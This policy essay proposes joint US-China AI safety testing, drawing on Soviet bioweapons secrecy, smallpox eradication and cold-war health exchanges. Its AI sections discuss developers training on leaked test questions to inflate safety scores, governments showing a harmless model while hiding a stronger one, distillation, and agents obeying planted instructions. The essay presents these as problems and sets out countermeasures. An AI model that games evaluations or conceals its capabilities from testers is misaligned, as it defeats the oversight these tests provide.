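Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the programme to a secret decree of 1928. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, point out that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their development or storage, so the programme was legal for its first four decades. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned development and storage too, in April 1972 and ratified it in 1975, but enlarged the programme. A new defence ministry directorate ran the military institutes, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical complex, had some 40 facilities of its own. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, dates the violation from 1975 and calls it possibly the most serious arms control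 failure of the Cold War.

Carus was reviewing the fullest account of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's 2012 history. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they spent about ten years interviewing roughly a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other people. Russia's archives on the programme are closed, and it is a crime for Russians to talk about it. Most of the scientists had worked for Biopreparat, where even managers lacked the clearance to learn what the leadership had decided. The history therefore covers the laboratories much better than the motives behind the programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whether the weapons were meant for use against the United States, China or Europe.

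The programme almost certainly existed and broke the treaty. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and scientists who defected and scientists who stayed in Russia agree that it did. Russian officials have since gone back to denying it, but they have not explained why Yeltsin would have admitted to something that never happened.

The evidence on smallpox is more mixed. Tucker and Zilinskas report that a military institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, began developing weapons from viruses, including smallpox, in the 1960s. Petr Burgasov, a retired general who had been a senior figure in the programme and never defected, told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that a smallpox test had killed civilians, according to RFE/RL. The larger claims about later years come mostly from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who defected in 1992. He put the smallpox stockpile at some 20 tons, according to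 The Independent. The reviewer for American Scientist noted that the account of the programme in Tucker's *Scourge* (2001) rests largely on Alibek. The same claim in Alibek's memoir, *Scourge* and a newspaper may therefore come from a single witness.

Alibek was well placed to know, and his account broadly matched an earlier defector's. But some beliefs from the 1990s have not held up. Henderson said in 2000 that Soviet scientists had put great effort into loading the virus into missiles. Leitenberg and Zilinskas later concluded that the Soviets never completed an intercontinental missile for this purpose.

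The outbreak at Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, shows how the different kinds of evidence fit together. Ten people caught smallpox there between August and October 1971, and three died. Soviet health officials imposed a quarantine, vaccinated the town and told the WHO nothing, although an international agreement obliged them to report the cases. The Kazakh scientist Bakyt Atshabar gave American researchers the secret medical report thirty years later. (Zilinskas's 2016 paper has the outbreak in 1972, with five deaths. The figures in the medical report are safer, because the doctors who fought the outbreak wrote them down at the time.)

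The report establishes that the outbreak happened, and it was clearly concealed, but experts still disagree about the cause. The doctors thought that a scientist on a research ship had caught the disease in a port, or that it had come from Afghanistan. Tucker and Zilinskas think the likely source was a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the same sea. Henderson objected that the ship's technician could have caught the virus naturally, since Afghanistan still had smallpox. But the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that she had never been to Afghanistan and that nobody who had been there fell ill. Burgasov's admission makes the test the more likely source, because a general has little reason to invent such a story about his own side. But Russia has not released any records of the test.

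### Whether the campaign gave cover to a cheat

Nearly 50 Soviet institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under the cover of bodies such as the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of agriculture and health, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some people worked on both public health and weapons. Zhdanov had proposed smallpox eradication in 1958, and by 1973 he chaired a scientific council that his deputy, Igor Domaradskij, later called the "brains" of the weapons programme. This account comes from Domaradskij's memoir, as cited in Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection*. Domaradskij was in a position to know, but the Center is an advocacy group, so the account needs some caution.

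A review of Alibek's book in The New York Review of Books repeats a story that a KGB man travelled to India with a Soviet medical team during the eradication campaign and brought home a dangerous strain of the virus. If true, this is what security officials fear from scientific exchanges, but it seems to be another story with a single witness.

The weapons programme was nearly forty years old when the intensified smallpox campaign began in 1967, which counts against the idea that it depended on the campaign. It also did not need India as a source of the virus, since travellers had repeatedly brought smallpox into the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Zilinskas explains the programme's expansion in the early 1970s without reference to smallpox eradication, and the motives he describes would have existed without the campaign. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted money for genetics and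 reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten drugs but would pay for one weapon. The generals feared American technology. The KGB told weapons scientists that the United States was still developing such weapons, which was false.

The campaign made the weapon more valuable, because countries stopped vaccinating once smallpox had disappeared and each new generation grew up without protection. Tucker calls this "a dark irony" in *A Pox on Smallpox*, his review of Henderson's memoir in Issues in Science and Technology. He also cites an estimate that eradication had saved 60 million lives by 2009. That is a large benefit, and no attack has ever come, but the people who decided to stop vaccinating did not know about the secret weapons programme.

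A more favourable reading, which most of the evidence supports, is that the campaign succeeded because it never relied on Soviet honesty about weapons. The laboratory at Bilthoven tested the Soviet vaccine. Searchers looked for patients and scars in villages where the Soviet government had no say, in countries such as Somalia, and a secret laboratory near Moscow could not change who there was immune or infected. The international commissions included experts from dozens of countries.

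Aralsk is the exception, because the campaign did rely on governments to report cases, and the Soviet government hid ten. The secrecy did no lasting damage, since local doctors had every reason to stop the outbreak and did so quickly, and it was long over when the WHO certified the world free of smallpox. There was some luck in that, because neighbouring countries cannot prepare for an outbreak that officials keep secret.

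The smallpox campaign could reach its own goal even if a participant cheated, but it could not make the world safe from smallpox as a weapon. Organisers of a joint AI test should likewise ask which of its conclusions would still be true if the other side were lying about everything outside the test.

### The last two collections of the virus

According to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, 75 laboratories across many countries still held smallpox virus in 1975, when the disease was disappearing, and only two did by 1984: the CDC in Atlanta and the Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow. The Russian collection is now at Vector, a research centre near Novosibirsk. Vector is one of the world's two authorised repositories, and it was a weapons laboratory when it belonged to Biopreparat.

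Experts convened by the WHO visit both places every two years, as *Smallpox* describes. They check whether the laboratories can keep the virus in and thieves out. Scientists who want to work with the live virus must also get approval from a WHO committee, according to *Are We Prepared in Case of a Possible Smallpox-Like Disease Emergence?*

Such a visit can show that the locks work, the staff follow the rules and the stock matches the inventory, but not that there is no other stock. Anyone with a sample can grow more, so every tube at Vector could be accounted for even if someone had made copies for another institute. Russia's military institutes remain closed to outsiders. The problem isn't limited to Russia, since Western officials have suspected North Korea and others of keeping the virus illegally.

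This limit has shaped the long argument over destroying the two collections. The World Health Assembly recommended destruction by 30 June 1999, but neither country carried it out. In 2011 the assembly put off the question again, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*. The US government at first supported destruction, but in late 1994 the Pentagon began pressing to keep the virus for research on drugs and vaccines, partly because of what the Soviet defectors had reported.

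Henderson wanted both collections destroyed. He accepted that nobody could rule out hidden stocks, but he thought governments could agree to treat anyone later found with the virus as guilty of a crime against humanity. His critics considered this naïve. Lev Sandakhchiev, who directed Vector, had a different objection. *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* argued that destroying stocks in civilian hands would not settle questions about secret military work. Sandakhchiev had an obvious interest in keeping his collection, but he was right on this point, because destruction would not have made possession any easier to detect, even though it would have made it easier to punish.

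Inspection can also fail to reassure when there is nothing to find, because an empty building could mean that a programme has ended or that it has moved. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and by 1972 its former laboratories were becoming cancer research centres. That August the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to see them. He complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial, and Zilinskas writes that the Soviets seemed unimpressed.

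In the late 1960s the United States fed the Soviet Union false information implying that it had a secret weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", because it may have strengthened Moscow's belief that the Americans were cheating, and so the case for cheating in return.

Two senior scientists uncovered the Soviet programme by defecting in 1989 and 1992; inspectors had not found this one either. By the first defection, the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for 14 years, and at its height the programme employed about 60,000 people. The historians judged American intelligence on it through the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". A safe way for employees to speak up would probably have been more useful than another round of visits.

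### A test that teaches the rival something dangerous

The history of biological weapons gives some support to the fear that a joint AI test would spread dangerous knowledge. Former Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that an article and a book published by an American weapons scientist shortly after the Second World War had done the most to convince Moscow of the weapons' value. Soviet designers also appear to have used American documents that Washington declassified in the 1970s. In 2001 the US government began to reclassify such papers, but it could not recall copies that had been circulating for more than 35 years.

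Nobody has publicly reported a comparable loss from an AI test, but this is weak reassurance because the United States and China have not run one together, and the International Network has relied heavily on public questions. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the methods testers use to bring out a dangerous ability can also help a developer to improve it. The political concern is broader. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for a slowdown for the sake of safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the essay also described a Chinese lead in the technology as a "grave danger" to America and other countries. Someone who holds both views could support safety testing in general but oppose any test that helped a Chinese company to catch up.

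The best safeguard is to choose a subject where the useful knowledge is defensive, such as planted instructions, and to have each side test its own models without sharing its methods for drawing out their abilities. A reviewer from each government should read the plan beforehand and be able to strike out any item without giving a reason, since the reason might itself be sensitive.

A rival can learn from a result even when it is published without details. If American testers announced that a model had completed a difficult attack on a network, Chinese engineers would learn that the attack was possible and might spend money on an approach they had thought hopeless. On dangerous subjects, the two sides could publish only whether a safeguard held, though this would make the finding harder for others to check.

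Refusing to test is also risky. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lim and Kok report that calls for independent safety evaluations became more urgent afterwards. A similar attack could come from either country's models and hit companies in both.

### Questions that leak

A test is less reliable once developers have seen the questions, because they can train a model to answer those and little else. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a set of tasks, but its developer has obtained 30 per cent of the tasks and trained the model to solve all of those. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58 per cent. On a safety test, a leak makes the model look safer than it is. If 20 per cent of new attacks succeed against a model, but its developer has trained it to resist half of the attacks on the test, only 10 per cent of the test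 attacks will succeed.

The worry that a government might pass another government's test questions to its own companies comes mainly from people who build tests, and it applies to friendly governments as much as rivals. No such case is public, but one would be hard to catch. In its July 2026 guidance, the Network already tells evaluators to report results from questions they have not used for tuning.

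Each side can protect itself by writing a fresh set of questions just before the test and comparing the model's results on the old and new sets. With 200 questions in each, a gap between 58 and 40 per cent would be more than three times what chance usually produces. To prove that nobody changed the questions afterwards, each side can publish a cryptographic hash of its set in advance. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file, and changing a single letter of the file would change the code.

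A small leak would escape this check. If the developer had seen only 5 per cent of the questions, the score would rise from 40 to 43 per cent, which could easily happen by chance. Each new set of questions also costs money, particularly if experts in two countries have to agree that it is as hard as the old one. The sides should assume that any question sent to a model on its owner's computers cannot be reused, and budget for replacements.

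### Distillation

There is already evidence of copying, though each side gives a different account of it. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that were copying their models through distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The companies' rules forbid customers to use distillation in this way.

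On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. They said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". A week later Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil from closed American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Five days after that, he met He Lifeng to discuss AI safety.

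Outsiders can't easily judge between the accusation and the denial, because the American companies hold the records of who sent which requests. Those companies have a commercial reason to accuse their competitors and a security reason to keep the records private. Still, the three agencies signed a specific charge against specific firms, and a one-word denial does not answer it. The Chinese government's wider complaint has more substance. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, since the Americans hope to widen their lead. To Beijing, three American companies pooling information against Chinese ones must look like part of the same effort.

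These companies could agree on this but not on testing one another's models. Sharing the signs of a suspicious customer requires very little of a company and protects all three, whereas a test may produce an embarrassing report. An incident channel between governments is attractive for the same reason.

The first difficulty the accusations create for a joint test is practical. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are among the Chinese companies whose participation would matter most. An American company that gave one of them special access to a model would have to explain this to the agencies that had just accused the Chinese company. Giving access to a Chinese university or ministry instead might not help, because the agencies suspect that the Chinese government knew about the companies' alleged conduct.

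The technical risk of copying is smaller than it sounds if access is narrow. The fraud strand of the 2025 agent test used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, or 1,404 runs per model. A company can cap testers at about that many runs, give them accounts that work only for the agreed tasks, and watch for unrelated requests. Most of the output would show an agent reading fake emails and moving imaginary money, which would be of little use for copying a model's best abilities. If the accusations are true, the firms have already obtained far more useful answers without permission.

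Special access adds a copying risk if the company switches off some of its filters, because testers can then collect answers that no ordinary customer could get. A modest number of very good answers may be worth more to a competitor than a large number of ordinary ones. A first test should therefore leave closed models' filters on or use open-weight models. Chinese testers would have no reason to smuggle answers out of a model they could download. Bessent's own remedy also favoured open models, as he urged Congress to support more American ones.

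### Visiting staff

Security services have long suspected visiting scientists of spying. The FBI and its Soviet counterparts followed the virologists of 1956, and in the story about India, if it is true, a spy did use a medical mission for espionage. The American charges of September 2026 concern companies that collected a model's answers remotely, so they are little evidence of whether visiting testers would steal secrets. There has been no American–Chinese programme of visits to learn from.

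The objection is strongest against tests inside a company's offices. A visitor might see training methods, overhear a conversation or get to know an employee who could later be persuaded to copy files. Bag searches would not prevent the last two. A government that asks to visit the other's laboratories may also face a demand for equal access, so it has to decide what it would show in return.

Most joint tests can avoid the problem, because testers do not need to be near the computers that run a model. The teams could meet in rented rooms with new machines that hold only the test software and its logs. Each government would approve the other's list of names, and the organisers would wipe or keep the machines afterwards. The visiting team should not need passwords to a company's internal network.

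Recruitment remains a risk, because people who work together for months become friends and an intelligence officer can exploit a friendship. But that familiarity is also one of the main benefits of cooperation. Dick learned about the paralysed child in Leningrad because Smorodintsev was willing to talk to him. Forbidding all private conversation would protect some secrets, but officials would probably hear less about what had gone wrong in a test. A sensible compromise is to let the scientists talk and require them to report any approach unrelated to the work.

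### A harmless model on show and a stronger one at home

The closest AI equivalent of the Soviet weapons programme would be a government that submitted a well-behaved model for testing while its army used a more capable one. No joint test has taken place, so there is no public evidence of either government doing this in one. But AI companies commonly have stronger models that outsiders have not seen. Britain's AISI tests models before their release and has referred to one only by a code name. The 2026 draft contract between OpenAI and Anthropic covered commercial models but not unreleased ones. A Chinese official could therefore raise this objection at least as easily as an American one.

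Technical checks can solve part of this problem by confirming that the model the two sides tested is the one people use. For an open-weight model, inspectors can compare hashes of the weights, as long as they can compute the hash on the machine where the model runs. For a closed model, testers can send the same tasks to the company's public service without identifying themselves and see whether it behaves as it did in the test. A clear difference would need an explanation, though the cause might be innocent, such as a routine update.

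None of this would reveal a separate model in another building. Inspecting data centres would help somewhat, because training a very large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Running a finished model takes less, and a copy of its weights can be kept on ordinary storage equipment. Like the smallpox virus, weights can be copied without changing the original, and counting the declared copies won't expose a hidden one. The Soviet example also suggests that a state can keep tens of thousands of people quiet for years. Protecting employees who report a hidden model might eventually expose one, but it would be unwise for either government to rely on this.

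The better defence is to pick a test whose result remains useful even if one side has a hidden model. Suppose the two governments find that widely used agents in both countries obey planted instructions in one case out of five, and the developers fix the fault. Banks and their customers are then safer, even if either army has secret models. The Tsinghua researcher Sun Chenghao made a similar argument for the incident channel, telling Lim and Kok that it required only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not prior strategic trust. A test meant to prove that neither country had an AI system for attacking power stations would be far less useful, because its conclusion would depend entirely on what each side chose to show.

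Both governments should state this limit in the published result by naming the versions they tested and saying that the finding covers no others. They should also not try to frighten each other by hinting at secret models. The Americans tried something similar with biological weapons in the 1960s and may have helped persuade the Soviets to build real ones.

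## Finding a host, money and staff, and surviving political crises

A joint test needs a host to employ the testers, pay for their machines and keep the work going when the two governments quarrel. A small unit at the WHO's headquarters in Geneva played a similar role in the smallpox campaign for more than ten years, led by an American and using mostly Soviet vaccine. The superpowers' direct medical exchanges had no such host, and they shrank sharply after 1979.

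### The smallpox unit in Geneva

The Soviet government at first objected to Henderson as director because it had proposed the campaign and thought a Russian should run it. When Henderson asked Venediktov for more vaccine in May 1967, Venediktov replied that his side had "checked you out" and now believed he was honest, a good scientist and interested only in smallpox. Manela's account of this exchange comes from Henderson's recollections. The vetting meant that Venediktov could defend his support for an American if anyone in Moscow questioned it.

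Soviet specialists also held senior posts, so the unit was neutral in the sense that both superpowers had staff in it. Ivan Ladnyi became an assistant director-general of the WHO and helped write the campaign's final report, and Henderson worked with Soviet officials to choose other Russian staff. Most of the medical and operational officers were on loan from their governments or hired directly by the campaign, and they included Russians, Swiss, Czechs, Egyptians, Indians and Pakistanis. More than 150,000 health workers from the affected countries did most of the work in the field.

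The two governments gave very different things:

| Contribution | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine given directly to other countries, 1958–1979 | 1.4 billion doses | 190 million doses |
| Vaccine given through the WHO, 1967–1984 | 298 million doses | 2.4 million doses |
| Payments into the campaign's account | Less than $1 million | $25 million |

The Soviet total of nearly 1.7 billion doses includes about 700 million sent out between 1961 and 1966, before the intensified campaign began. The campaign itself therefore received at most about a billion Soviet doses, which was still far more than anyone else could have supplied.

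International donors spent $98 million on smallpox eradication from 1967 to 1979, or about $7.5 million a year. About a third came from the budgets of the WHO and other international organisations, to which the United States was the largest contributor. Sweden, the Netherlands, Canada, Denmark and a Japanese shipbuilding foundation each gave more than $1 million. Some accounts put the cost at about $300 million because they include what the affected countries spent on their own programmes. By the standard estimate, vaccination and other protection against smallpox cost the United States about $150 million in 1968 alone. At that rate, it could recover its direct payments to the eradication effort about two months after ending those measures.

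### What the WHO contributed and where it got in the way

The WHO's annual World Health Assembly gave the campaign a way to hold governments to account. Before each assembly, Henderson briefed the American and Soviet delegations and relied on them to keep smallpox on the agenda. He could then publicly embarrass countries that had made little progress. Between assemblies, he asked American and Soviet diplomats to press uncooperative health officials, including some in the WHO's own regional offices.

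He needed that help because many WHO officials disliked the campaign. They wanted to build permanent clinics and basic health services, and saw an attack on a single disease as a distraction. A few months after the assembly approved the money, two of Candau's deputies told the regional offices to give basic services the highest priority and to consider using smallpox resources for them. Their view was reasonable, especially for countries with few clinics, but it could have taken resources the campaign needed. An AI test would run a similar risk inside an organisation whose main interest was training or economic development, so its money should be kept in a separate account that the host cannot spend on anything else.

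Henderson handled disagreements with the Soviets privately. In a confidential 1968 memorandum, he told a colleague that "time and persistence" would resolve problems and that staff should not discuss them openly. He dealt with the weak batches of Soviet vaccine this way. Discretion kept the vaccine coming, but it would be dangerous for the host of an AI test to keep a serious fault secret for as long as the developer wanted. The host could tell the developer first and set a date for publication, as computer security researchers commonly do.

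Henderson remembered only one political quarrel, over a quotation from a novel. A Swedish consultant had encouraged the staff with a passage by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn about the "final inch" of a difficult task, and the phrase became a slogan. Ladnyi insisted that the final report leave it out. Henderson called this the only real failure in the collaboration, though Manela finds from the archives that relations were more fragile than he suggested. Giving up the quotation was a minor concession. A host should expect each side to want some control over a report's wording, and should protect the results and methods first.

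### The health agreement of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on medical science and public health in Moscow on 23 May 1972. A joint committee of health officials from both countries chose the projects and reviewed them at its meetings, and each country's institutes did the work. The committee later added subjects such as arthritis and influenza.

The two sides gave each other different things here too. The blood-fat clinics in Moscow and Leningrad followed an American protocol, while several Soviet drugs went to the United States. American doctors tested one of them, a cancer drug from Soviet Latvia called ftorafur, on patients in the 1970s. They found that high doses could affect the nervous system, and the FDA never licensed it, although Japanese doctors went on to use it widely. The United States still gained from the exchange, even if ftorafur and the disappointing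 moricizine may look like little to receive for American methods. The early tests of ftorafur showed the drug's limits, and the Soviet clinics gave American researchers a comparison they could not have made at home. Counting visits or documents would not show which side gained more.

The best evidence of how much Washington valued the agreement comes from later crises, when presidents had to decide which exchanges to cut.

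### What survived the invasion of Afghanistan

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Jimmy Carter soon deferred most of the cultural and economic exchanges then under discussion. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Ronald Reagan announced that he would not renew the agreements on energy and on science and technology, and ordered a review of the others. An agreement on space also lapsed in 1982, but the health agreement stayed in force.

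The health agreement survived partly because it renewed automatically for another five years unless one side gave notice. A president had to act to end it, whereas the agreement on science and technology would expire if he did nothing. Medicine also raised fewer fears about military technology than energy or space did.

The agreements on health, housing, agriculture and the environment stayed in force, but in June 1984 Reagan said that work under them had waned because their joint committees had not met to plan any. He proposed to revive work under all four, which suggests that his administration thought them useful. At the Geneva summit of November 1985, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to "resume" cooperation against cancer. The 1972 committee had been a sensible way to choose projects, but it also made it easy for politicians to stop new ones without cancelling anything.

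Work that needed no new decision did better. Researchers kept tracing deaths among the men examined at the Moscow and Leningrad clinics in the 1970s, and Russians and Americans published joint results in 1993. The local teams already had the names and the first blood tests, so they could continue with few visits. Political tension also did not block the finding that smallpox had been eradicated, which the World Health Assembly accepted unanimously in May 1980 while Washington was organising a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

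Personal friendships could also survive political crises. In 1980, Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who had worked on sudden cardiac death with Soviet colleagues, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War with the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov. Their friendship gave doctors in both countries a way to talk when their governments barely did, though it did not keep the official projects going.

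Hotez describes a presidential commission that the United States and Russia set up in 2009, whose health work included polio eradication and malaria control. The United States suspended it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Three years later, Hotez proposed a new vaccine programme and suggested starting it through a non-profit, the Sabin Vaccine Institute. A diplomatic dispute is less likely to disrupt a non-profit's work, though its scientists still need visas and permission to share material.

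### Two cancer institutes in Linxian

The closest precedent between the United States and China is a pair of nutrition trials in Linxian, a rural county in Henan province with some of the world's highest rates of cancer of the oesophagus and upper stomach. The US National Cancer Institute and the Cancer Institute of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences ran the trials together. Local people ate few fruits and vegetables, and the researchers tested whether vitamins and minerals would prevent some of the cancers.

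The larger trial gave daily pills to 29,584 adults aged 40 to 69 from March 1986 to May 1991. It tested four groups of nutrients at once:

- A: vitamin A and zinc
- B: two B vitamins, riboflavin and niacin
- C: vitamin C and molybdenum
- D: beta-carotene, vitamin E and selenium

Four nutrient groups allow 16 combinations, but the researchers used only eight: a placebo, AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD and ABCD. Each nutrient group appears in four of the eight, so about 14,800 people took it and about as many did not. One trial could therefore test all four groups, with nearly the full number of participants for each. However, the design could not separate any special effect of taking A with B from that of taking C with D. AI testers could use the same design to compare four safeguards in eight versions of an agent.

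William Blot of the National Cancer Institute and his colleagues published the main results in 1993. People who took beta-carotene, vitamin E and selenium had a death rate 9 per cent lower than those who did not (plausible range 1 to 16 per cent), and a death rate from stomach cancer 21 per cent lower. The other nutrient groups made no significant difference to deaths. The evidence for a benefit was modest, because a trial with four treatments and several causes of death has many chances to produce a striking figure, and because people in Linxian were already poorly nourished. The smaller trial gave 3,318 people with abnormal cells in the oesophagus either a broad mixture of vitamins and minerals or a placebo. Deaths from the cancers being studied were 8 per cent lower among those given the mixture, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

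Local health workers in Linxian handed out the pills and followed the participants. American and Chinese specialists reviewed the evidence for the cancer diagnoses together, whereas the review of diagnoses in the Soviet polio trials was left to the teams running them. Researchers from both institutes analysed the records and signed the reports, so neither side had to rely on the other's summary. They were still publishing on the same participants decades later.

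The trial also continued after Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 and President George H. W. Bush suspended high-level contacts with China. People in Linxian kept taking their pills for almost two more years. By the time of the killings, local staff could run the trial from day to day, and stopping it would have wasted three years of work.

The Linxian vitamin trial was an easier case than joint AI testing, because in the 1980s Washington regarded Beijing as a useful partner against Moscow and a vitamin pill had no military value. Rules on medical data have also become stricter since then. China has required official permission to send human genetic material abroad since 1998, and American rules introduced in 2025 restrict transfers of large sets of Americans' health data to China. An AI test that uses invented emails and bank accounts would avoid these restrictions.

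### How Chinese military scholars read the smallpox campaign

Scholars at the People's Liberation Army Naval Medical University have already used the smallpox campaign as a guide to cooperation with the United States. Their paper on Covid-19 vaccines, *Ethical Dilemmas in Global Vaccine Cooperation and Countermeasures* (Liu, Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2022), appeared in a Chinese journal of medical ethics.

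They argue that the superpowers' rivalry shaped the campaign throughout, but that health experts and mid-level officials agreed on what science could do and brought their leaders along. They first recommend rebuilding agreement among such people through regular exchanges and a larger role for specialists in policymaking. They also want a formal mechanism for top leaders to share information about epidemics. Manela, whom they cite, thinks the mid-level officials did well partly because their leaders had stopped paying attention. The two recommendations may therefore conflict, since a mechanism that needs leaders to meet will stop when they refuse to.

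Liu and colleagues also stress the votes of poorer countries, which gave the campaign its budget in 1966. They write that China should bring such countries together and speak with them in the United Nations, the WHO and the G20. An American negotiator may see this as a plan to outvote Washington, although Henderson benefited from the same votes, over the objections of his own government's delegation.

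Their account of American motives is less reliable. They report that American officials joined the campaign to "enlist the Soviets to assist in their own demise", but that phrase is Manela's summary of how a hard-line anti-communist might have justified the programme. The mistake is understandable, because one American official did call health aid a tool that could penetrate "any Iron or Bamboo curtain". Arguments that American officials make to win support at home can be presented decades later, in a rival's scholarship, as the real purpose of the project.

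An organiser can use the article as political cover, because a Chinese official who proposes technical cooperation with Americans can point to a military university that has recommended something similar. The article does not discuss AI or bind any Chinese ministry. It also does not mention the Soviet smallpox weapons, a surprising omission for military medical scholars.

### Possible hosts for AI testing

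No existing organisation has members from both countries, a team of testers and access to the most capable models. As of late 2026, the candidates compare as follows:

| Host | Members | Technical staff | Access to models | Likely to be acceptable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Ten, including the United States but not China | Those of its members | Open-weight models; the American and British institutes also test some closed ones | Washington |
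| United Nations bodies | Nearly every state | Experts who review research; no testing laboratory | None of their own | Beijing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China and Russia | No testing team announced | None announced | Beijing |
| Singapore | One state, which belongs to the International Network | Its AI safety institute | Open-weight models; closed ones if the companies agree | Possibly both |
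| Direct American–Chinese office | Two | Nobody named so far | Whatever the two governments can obtain | Possibly both |

The International Network has the most experience. Britain's institute alone employs more than 100 technical staff. The Network has also begun to work out how much to disclose about an evaluation, a problem that would complicate any joint test with China. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute has written a paper that recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding dangerous test questions and working jailbreaks. China could hardly join now as an equal, since the ten members have already written their first rules. But it could take part in a single exercise without joining, if the Network let Chinese specialists help plan it.

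Both countries belong to the United Nations, and Beijing wants it to be the main channel for governing AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but the panel's job is to assess existing research, and Washington voted against appointing its members. Trump's rejection of global AI rules at Shenzhen, which Euronews reported, makes a new United Nations laboratory even less likely. A briefing on the summer's conferences from the Washington think tank Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), described the two countries as moving further apart. The United Nations could still receive a finished report and share the credit, which would require little of Washington.

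China's own candidate is the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders and places WAICO outside the United Nations system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing, and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental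 AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

Xi has promised 5,000 places over five years for training people from developing countries in AI. That may be very useful to them, but it does not provide a team that can test a model. American officials would also find it hard to defend sending test material to WAICO, which is based in Shanghai and has Russia among its founders. WAICO would make more sense as a place to present results to countries outside the International Network, and perhaps to recruit testers for languages that neither superpower covers well.

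Singapore is the most promising place to do the work. Its AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, has led joint tests in Mandarin as well as English. In 2025 Singapore also brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. At the Seoul meeting its institute published guidance on testing whole AI systems in realistic settings, as tests of agents require. Beijing might object that Singapore belongs to the International Network, but Canadian and Dutch laboratories tested Soviet vaccine even though their countries belonged to NATO.

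American export controls could be a greater obstacle than Singapore's alliances. AsiaOne reports that the rules the Commerce Department tightened in November cover advanced chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad, and that Bessent told CNBC remote access "has been curtailed". A Chinese tester who logged in to a Singaporean machine might therefore need an American licence. The organisers could ask for one in advance or use Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy with a licence. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. That is enough for Llama 3.1 405B, which the Network tested in 2024 and which needs about 810 gigabytes at two bytes for each of its 405 billion parameters.

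A direct office would be closest to the people who can give permission. It could grow out of the dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September, though they describe that dialogue slightly differently. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls the November meeting the "next round", which suggests that the dialogue is already under way.

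Neither government has named staff for such an office, but both could find people. CAISI is the obvious choice in Washington, though its report on DeepSeek would make Chinese officials wary. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also has specialists who have studied the subject, including Camp and Bachman, who wrote *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing universities and research institutes.

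A direct office would be vulnerable because it would depend on the whole US-China relationship. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit produced the AI channel alongside talks on trade and military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that new chip controls, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could all strain the present calm. If one of these stops the talks, an office set up within them would probably close too.

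The better arrangement is to divide the job. The two governments would give permission through their dialogue, and Singapore would provide the machines, rooms and a small permanent staff. Each government would pay its own specialists and lend them for at least two years, as Washington lent Henderson. Each would also pay its share of running costs in advance, so that neither could stop a test halfway by withholding money.

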